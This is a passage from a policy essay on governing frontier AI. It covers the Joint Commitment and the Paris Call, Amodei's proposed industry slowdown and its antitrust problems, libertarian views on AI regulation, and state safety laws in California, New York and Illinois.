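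Under the test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a company is accountable only if somebody can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if it performs badly. The auditors might satisfy the first condition. A determined board could satisfy the other two by dismissing a chief executive, but the board answers to the company's owners, not to the people a model might harm.

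Libertarians have more reason to like the Joint Commitment, because the companies accepted it without a legal order. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, opposes self-regulation. She says Meta started overseeing itself around 2018, largely to keep the government away, and that jury trials later revealed it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children. She wants officials to apply existing laws on negligence, defective products and deception, and Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Lawsuits over negligence and defective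 products usually come after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst cases. Mandatory testing is the stronger part of her proposal because it would happen earlier and cover companies that had made no voluntary commitments.

The Joint Commitment includes no Chinese developer, and many smaller American companies had no part in it either. Smaller companies were already unhappy in August, when officials met the leading developers at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish its rules.

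The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is more international. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's report that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had already accepted outside evaluation in the Joint Commitment.

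Neither pledge does much about a model that anyone can download, because a company can monitor a model only on its own computers. The alerts promised in Paris might at least warn others that somebody is misusing a downloaded copy.

### Agreements to slow down

The Joint Commitment also omits a slowdown in capabilities development, the most ambitious idea its signatories had discussed that month. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him the same day.

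Amodei proposed three steps. First, a company would give independent evaluators lasting access to its systems, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Anthropic said it would do this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software by itself might have to pass safety tests before its developer could train it further. The companies might also limit their computing power or their use of AI to build better AI. Finally, countries, including non-democratic ones, would join an agreement with international inspections.

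The second step could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those among competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output, and weigh the benefits of others against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow development together could look like a restriction on output, and that if a court condemned it automatically, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded research together and each chose its own timetable, but they want an agreement because none of them wants to slow down alone.

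AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also feared a waiver might strengthen the largest developers.

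Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy under which federal officials generally accepted the exchange of technical information about cyber threats. Companies could probably share details of a dangerous fault in a model in the same way. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also sees no need for an exemption.

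Even so, companies have little official guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Private plaintiffs could also sue over an agreement that federal officials had decided not to challenge.

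A libertarian could fairly object that the state is using antitrust law to obstruct a voluntary precaution, since without that law the companies could sign any agreement they liked. But Cowen's worry about protection agencies applies to these companies too, because a group that can punish a member for developing AI too fast can also punish one for charging too little.

The agreement would also last only as long as the signatories stayed ahead of everyone else. If they were nine months ahead of the best outside developer, they could spend that time on safety, but if they waited a year, the outsider would reach the dangerous capability first. Publishing weights could shorten their lead, because outsiders could start from a recent model instead of training their own. Amodei recognises this problem, and his last step brings in other governments and inspections.

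### Duties that are already law

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, calls himself a libertarian on most questions and opposes almost all AI regulation. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he makes one exception. He wants the state to help manage the risk that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe. He argues that catastrophes are very bad, and that protecting people from them is part of national defence, which is one of the main purposes of a state. He also argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent them. If someone used Anthropic's model in a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could pay at most 16 per cent of it.

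Ball's last reason is that governments will not ignore a technology that they or their enemies could use as a weapon. He fears that officials will try to keep advanced AI for themselves, and he thinks libertarians who deny the danger will have no influence when that happens. He would therefore place private institutions between the state and the developers to give the government limited control. His proposal keeps part of the case for private inspection but accepts that somebody must have authority over a developer who refuses to be inspected.

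No federal law yet imposes general safety duties on frontier developers. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Three states have gone further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties:

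| State | Duties of large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo annual independent audits | Law in force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

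The Illinois law will require large developers to undergo outside audits whether or not they signed the Joint Commitment. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which may matter little to a developer that earns billions. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't cover a small company or individual that downloads a powerful model and removes the safeguards.
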